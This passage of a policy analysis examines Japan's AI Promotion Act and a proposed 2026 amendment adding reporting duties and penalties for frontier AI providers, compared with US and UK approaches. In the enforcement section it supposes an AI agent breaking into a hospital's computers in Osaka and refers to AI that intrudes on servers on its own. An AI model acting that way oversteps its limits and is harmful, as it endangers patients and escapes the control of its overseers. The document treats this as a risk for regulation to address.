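In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a British AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Ministers could reject a general law and still take narrower powers through the cyber bill. But Reynolds's worry applies to the clause as well, because a foreign company that objected to inspections could withhold its models.

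### How the mechanisms compare

| | Japan | United States (federal) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | An AI statute, guidelines and older laws | Executive orders, voluntary agreements and older laws | Shared principles and existing regulators' powers |
| Main bodies | AI Strategy Headquarters | White House, NSA and CAISI | Sector regulators and the AI Security Institute |
| AI-specific duty on developers | Cooperate with government measures, with no penalty for refusal | None under the June 2026 order | None under the shared principles |
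| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Proposed change | Duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI | Override of state AI laws | Powers to inspect and test AI companies |

Japan's stated ambition to be the "world's most AI-friendly country" resembles the language of American AI policy, and Japan has also removed rules. By May 2025, according to CSIS, the government had revised about 98% of 8,162 "analog" provisions, such as requirements for a person to inspect something by eye. But these reforms removed rules that stopped companies using AI in place of people, whereas Trump withdrew federal oversight of the companies that build AI.

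Habuka finds that Japan and the United States both prefer to regulate AI sector by sector under existing law. He does not compare Japan with Britain, but the description fits Britain at least as well, since Japan's ministries enforce older laws in their own fields much as Britain's regulators do. The main difference is that Japan gave the job of coordinating AI policy to a headquarters with a legal mandate, while Britain mostly left it to separate regulators. Japan's statute also makes its policy steadier than an executive order would, because the Diet has to vote to change it.

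The most important similarity between Japan and Britain is probably that most leading AI companies are based outside both countries. The Commons committee notes that firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models, and Japan also relies heavily on foreign AI. The US government can rely on informal pressure because many of these companies are American. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes the US government as governing AI through security policy and government purchasing instead of a regulatory regime. Japan's duty to cooperate is legally stronger than an American invitation to take part in testing, but it is likely to have less effect on an American company.

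### Where analysts placed Japan

Early commentary mostly compared Japan with Europe. When the Act passed, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, grouped Japan with Singapore and South Korea as more relaxed than the EU. It quoted Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that Japanese authorities often use administrative penalties only as a last resort, so policymakers might expect guidance to be enough. Another analyst, Seth Hays, said that the law empowered the government to develop an enforcement mechanism later. He was right that tougher rules might follow, but the Act gives ministers no power to create penalties, so the government has to ask the Diet for an amendment.

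In a CSIS analysis, Habuka treats Japan's position as more distinctive. He argues that Japan stayed "consistent and stable" in 2025 while the United States pursued dominance and the EU began simplifying its AI law to help its companies compete. He also sees much in common, since all three promote AI, use it in government, fund research on safety testing and work closely with industry. In his view, they differ most in what they want from other countries. The United States tries to export its values along with its technology, while Japan seeks "pluralistic interoperability".

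He means that countries keep their own values and legal systems but make their rules and standards compatible enough to work together. His main example is the Hiroshima AI Process, in which G7 countries with quite different laws agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Companies can report on how they follow the code, and Habuka suggests that Japan could use this reporting system when it investigates advanced models. He hopes Japan can become a trusted link between countries with different approaches.

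Habuka usefully points out that a company can break EU law by skipping a required process, such as risk management, while in Japan enforcement usually depends on whether harm has occurred. He also suggests that Europeans see AI strictly as a tool, while the Japanese are more comfortable with AI judging people, and that this helps explain why only the EU requires human oversight. This is less convincing, because Japan's own business guidelines now ask companies to build human judgement into AI agents. Japan's general preference for guidance over legal duties explains the difference more simply.

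His claim that Japan held steady was accurate for about a year. The first AI Basic Plan and the guideline of December 2025 kept to the Act's voluntary approach. But the government revised the plan after seven months, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the draft cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a reason for concern about cyberattacks. The draft amendment of November 2026 then departed from that approach by adding penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

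Habuka did expect the government to keep revising its measures, including laws if necessary, and an amendment 18 months after the Act passed is consistent with that. But this means that only Japan's procedure is stable, and companies need to know the policy when they decide what to build.

Interoperability also depends on access to the models, which Habuka hardly considers. If the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, compatible standards will not help Japan's AI Safety Institute test a model it cannot obtain. Britain is in a similar position. Its Cabinet Office said that the AI Security Institute's latest tests in October followed work with the developers and the US government, which suggests that access already depends partly on Washington.

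## Has voluntary cooperation been enough to manage AI risk?

The Japanese government no longer thinks voluntary cooperation is enough to manage the most capable AI. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries. It proposed safety duties, compulsory reports and penalties for providers of high-performance AI, while keeping the voluntary approach for all other AI. Nobody outside government knows how often companies refused or what harm resulted, so the case for change depends heavily on the limits of the Act itself.

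### The case for guidance

Supporters of soft law usually cite its speed first. The law firm Baker McKenzie argues that guidelines let ministries respond to new technology without waiting for legislation, and spare start-ups and small firms from overly detailed rules. But fast revision leaves companies little time to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy said the government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft of its second AI Basic Plan in June 2026. The association had made the same complaint about the December 2025 guideline.

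Guidelines can also be slow to revise. In August 2026 a group of experts began reviewing the list of AI risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. By its third meeting, on 26 October, it had produced only a draft classification, according to *AI Risk Review Group Reaches Draft Classification after Three Meetings* (2026), on the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The secretariat kept its papers for all three meetings private, although the policy is to revise guidance openly with companies and others. A separate group started on the amendment two days after the third meeting and had the outline of a bill within a month. This comparison makes legislation look faster than it is, because the Diet has not yet seen the bill, but Japan can evidently draft binding law quickly when ministers want it.

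Another argument is that Japanese companies follow official guidance even when it isn't binding. In *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (2025), an article for the International Bar Association, the lawyers Inoue and Kamata describe a tradition of "regulation by guidance" that officials often prefer to punishment. They expect the voluntary business guidelines to influence courts, public purchasing and investors.

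In a 2026 review for the journal *Risk Sciences*, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo explain why voluntary cooperation can work in Japan. According to the publisher's summary (KeAi Publishing, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*), ministries are used to steering companies through recommendations, companies care about compliance and reputation, and organised business works closely with government. Together, these habits can make voluntary guidelines constrain Japanese companies in practice, but foreign developers may not share them.

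Baker McKenzie adds that some guidelines are tied to subsidies. When a farmer or cooperative uses a subsidy to buy smart farming equipment, the service contract has to follow the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts, which protect farmers' know-how. The firm notes that some scholars call this "semi-hard law". It gives the government leverage over suppliers that want subsidised customers, but probably not over frontier developers that sell worldwide.

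### What happened when the government asked

The clearest evidence from practice is a short passage in the working group's draft report of 18 November. The group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, the provision for gathering information and giving advice. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Outline of AI Act Review Limits Penalties* (2026) points out that the group identified neither the companies nor the inquiries. It is therefore unclear whether the companies were foreign or Japanese, and whether the questions concerned a dangerous model or something minor. Even so, the passage shows that the legal duty to cooperate does not guarantee the government an answer.

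Members had already criticised Article 16 at the group's first meeting on 28 October, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders for High-Performance AI* (2026). The published minutes do not identify speakers. One comment was that voluntary information gathering works in some places but not others, and that it may be time to make some disclosure compulsory.

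The group also discussed whether officials could ask for reports when harm was only likely, since Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which AI has already infringed people's rights. Officials can probably ask early, because the article also covers general information on AI trends, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. This matters little for a misleading advertisement and much more for a cyberattack on a hospital, when advice after the event comes too late.

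The first meeting also identified a gap in regulation before a product reaches users. Japan's sector laws apply close to the point of use, for instance to a bank or a carmaker, and no binding rules cover the development and testing of the model itself. The business guidelines do address developers, but following them is voluntary.

An earlier case looks better for the voluntary approach. In June 2023 Japan's privacy commission issued a formal warning to OpenAI over transparency and safeguards. Inoue and Kamata say that such warnings set a baseline for compliance although they are not legally binding. As of July 2025 the commission had issued no further public warnings and taken no specific enforcement action. The warning may have worked, or the commission may only have been cautious, since regulators elsewhere had imposed injunctions or other sanctions on AI companies. The warning also came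 two years before the Act and concerned personal data, where Japan already had binding law, so it provides little evidence about whether guidance works without penalties.

The *Risk Sciences* review found mixed results on adoption, the Act's main purpose. Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, and the share of companies trying it approached international levels. But the gap in deployment between large and small firms did not narrow. Wang explains that promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not supply the capital, technical staff or managerial authority a small firm needs to rebuild its systems around it. In the review's findings, the Act's effect is hard to separate from the general spread of generative AI.

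The paper is more sceptical about using voluntary compliance to manage risk, and cautions that it protects poorly against rare events with severe consequences. This seems right, because a company's reputation suffers only after the event, and a good record on everyday problems is weak evidence that the company would prevent something that has never happened.

Wang and Yokoyama also warn that a law written to promote AI may make it harder to regulate AI later. But they point out that the government can adjust the Basic Plan every year without reopening the law, and that this arrangement survived a change of prime minister. The government has since outlined tougher rules, so the law did not lock it into its original approach. However, the Basic Plan cannot create duties or penalties for companies, so the government had to reopen the law to add them.

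### How the government changed course

In April 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's panel on AI and Web3 prepared a proposal to study penalties for businesses that ignore the government's requests for information (Asia Today, *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy*, 2026). The panel cited overseas services that had produced images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. It wanted the operators to explain their safeguards, how they handled training data and what they had done to correct the problem. It also wanted the government to take more action against services that repeatedly infringe copyright.

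On 19 May the same panel published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which includes a section on shifting the focus from the strength of regulation to the "design of trust". According to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026), the party promoted a "responsible" form of agile governance that combines soft and hard law and might include fines. The party thus kept the existing policy's name but accepted that guidance alone might not be enough.

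The second Basic Plan, which promised to keep reviewing the Act, followed in July, and the working group began in October under the Act's review clause. Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the seven-member group, which consists of three academics, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. At the first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that it was no longer adequate to argue simply over whether to tighten or loosen regulation. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a conference on AI security hosted by France that Japan would review the Act and related systems.

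Officials gave the group a first draft of the new rules on 11 November. The officials divided AI into four categories by capability and type of risk, and proposed hard law only for AI above a certain level of performance, and only for specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three categories. The group kept this approach a week later, writing that regulating AI development and use as such would not be appropriate and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI.

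The group attributed the change to growing concern in 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. It confined the new rules to these dangers, so copyright and deepfakes, which had prompted the ruling party's first call for penalties, would stay mostly under older laws and guidelines. For example, a video service that imitates manga characters could probably still ignore officials' questions without being fined.

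### What the companies told the working group

The group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun described three of the other submissions.

Anthropic's Japanese office told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models, and suggested legally requiring serious-incident reports and six-monthly risk reports. It also wanted countries to accept one another's paperwork, so that companies could use one model evaluation and one report for all of them. A company's report under the Hiroshima AI Process could then count towards its legal duties in Japan.

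Google was more cautious, advising against a "rigid approach" and opposing any duties that a company must meet before offering a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to match the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also asked the government to apply safety standards to every company, regardless of its size, its country of origin or whether it publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works).

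SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, wanted the government to demand only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. Its main worry was that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, Japanese companies that took precautions would carry most of the burden and compete at a disadvantage.

All three positions fit the companies' interests. Anthropic already has to meet Californian and European rules, so a Japanese law that accepts the same reports would add little work. SB Intuitions would gain if its foreign rivals had the same duties. Both companies may still be right, and Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because the company concedes that the voluntary system it operates under is inadequate.

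Google's point about duplicate reports is sensible, but its limit on which incidents to report is harder to defend. A near miss, or an attack in another country, can reveal the same weakness in a model before it harms anyone in Japan. The 18 November draft goes somewhat further than Google wanted. Companies would report serious harm when it occurs, and the government could also collect information when serious harm is likely.

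### How the proposed enforcement would work

The group outlined the draft bill on 27 November. *Japan Plans to Revise Its AI Law* (2026), a summary of Kyodo's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT Home, describes the sequence of recommendation, order and penalty. Together with the draft of 18 November, it suggests that enforcement would work like this:

1. The provider takes safety measures. Its AI must refuse, for example, to explain methods of cyberattack or how to make biological weapons, and the provider must prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own.
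2. The provider reports serious harm to the government, and answers when the government demands a report.
3. If officials judge the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to act.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, the government can penalise it.

The group calls this an indirect penalty, and it resembles South Korea's approach to high-impact AI. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Osaka. Today officials can ask the company what went wrong, and it can decline without penalty. Under the proposal, a provider within the law's scope would have to report the incident and answer questions, and officials could order it to improve its safeguards. The AI law would still not penalise it for having poor safeguards at the time, though the hospital might have a claim under older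 laws.

This arrangement deals directly with the failure the group found in Article 16, but it deters carelessness less than it deters refusal to comply. A company could spend little on safety, wait for officials to notice and then follow their recommendation without legal penalty. For the severe harms the group has in mind, officials might notice only after the damage is done. Members raised the possibility of direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety is at stake, but the draft of 18 November rejected direct penalties. Such penalties would require the law to define adequate safety for systems that change every few months, and companies could fairly complain if the definition were poor.

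The draft was also unclear about when penalties would apply. In one passage, the group attached them to ignoring a recommendation or a request for a report. In its list of proposed provisions, it attached them to breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order. Kyodo's account is more lenient, with a company that ignored a recommendation receiving an order before any penalty. The difference matters most for incident reports. If the government could penalise only companies that refused a specific request, the duty to report would be much weaker, because officials have no reason to ask about an incident that a company has concealed.

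### Who the amendment would cover

The rules would cover a provider only if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use the service to some extent. Foreign companies would be covered on the same terms, and Jiji Press, in a story carried by Tuoi Tre News, said the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The group is considering an exemption for specialised services that are low-risk by design. People and companies that only use AI would face no penalties. A firm that builds another company's model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's supplier, because the group thinks the supplier is better placed to make the model safe.

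The second test helps companies know whether the law applies to them, but it works poorly for cyberattacks because someone abroad can attack a Japanese target with a model that has hardly any Japanese customers. In October, members noted a related difficulty with models whose weights are openly published. Anyone can run a copy, and officials may not know who developed the model.

The focus on services also leaves much of AI development outside the amendment. In a paper of 11 November, officials asked how the law should treat research, development and supply, and a week later the group decided to cover those who provide AI services. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally may therefore have no duties under the amendment until it offers the model to others. California, by contrast, already requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

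Several other questions were still open when the group issued its draft on 18 November:

- **The performance threshold.** Members looked at the European and Californian thresholds for training compute. One argued that Japan would also need to measure capabilities, because the compute required would fall.
- **The penalties.** The draft gave neither their type nor their maximum.
- **The Japan AI Safety Institute.** The group wants this public body, which evaluates models, to have a larger role but did not describe it. Companies do not yet know whether they would have to give it models to test.
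- **Enforcement abroad.** The draft did not explain how Japan would make a foreign company obey an order. Its list of legal provisions had no equivalent of South Korea's requirement for a local representative.

Enforcement abroad is probably the hardest of these to settle. With penalties, the government could act when a Japanese company refuses to answer, but a company with no staff or assets in Japan may ignore an order just as it ignored a request. The government could then try to restrict the company's service, but that would also cut off its Japanese users. Kyodo reported earlier in November that protecting those users would be a problem if the law covered American model developers, according to IT Home's *Japan Considers Penalties for Out-of-Control Frontier AI* (2026).

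The amendment is still only a proposal. The government aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.
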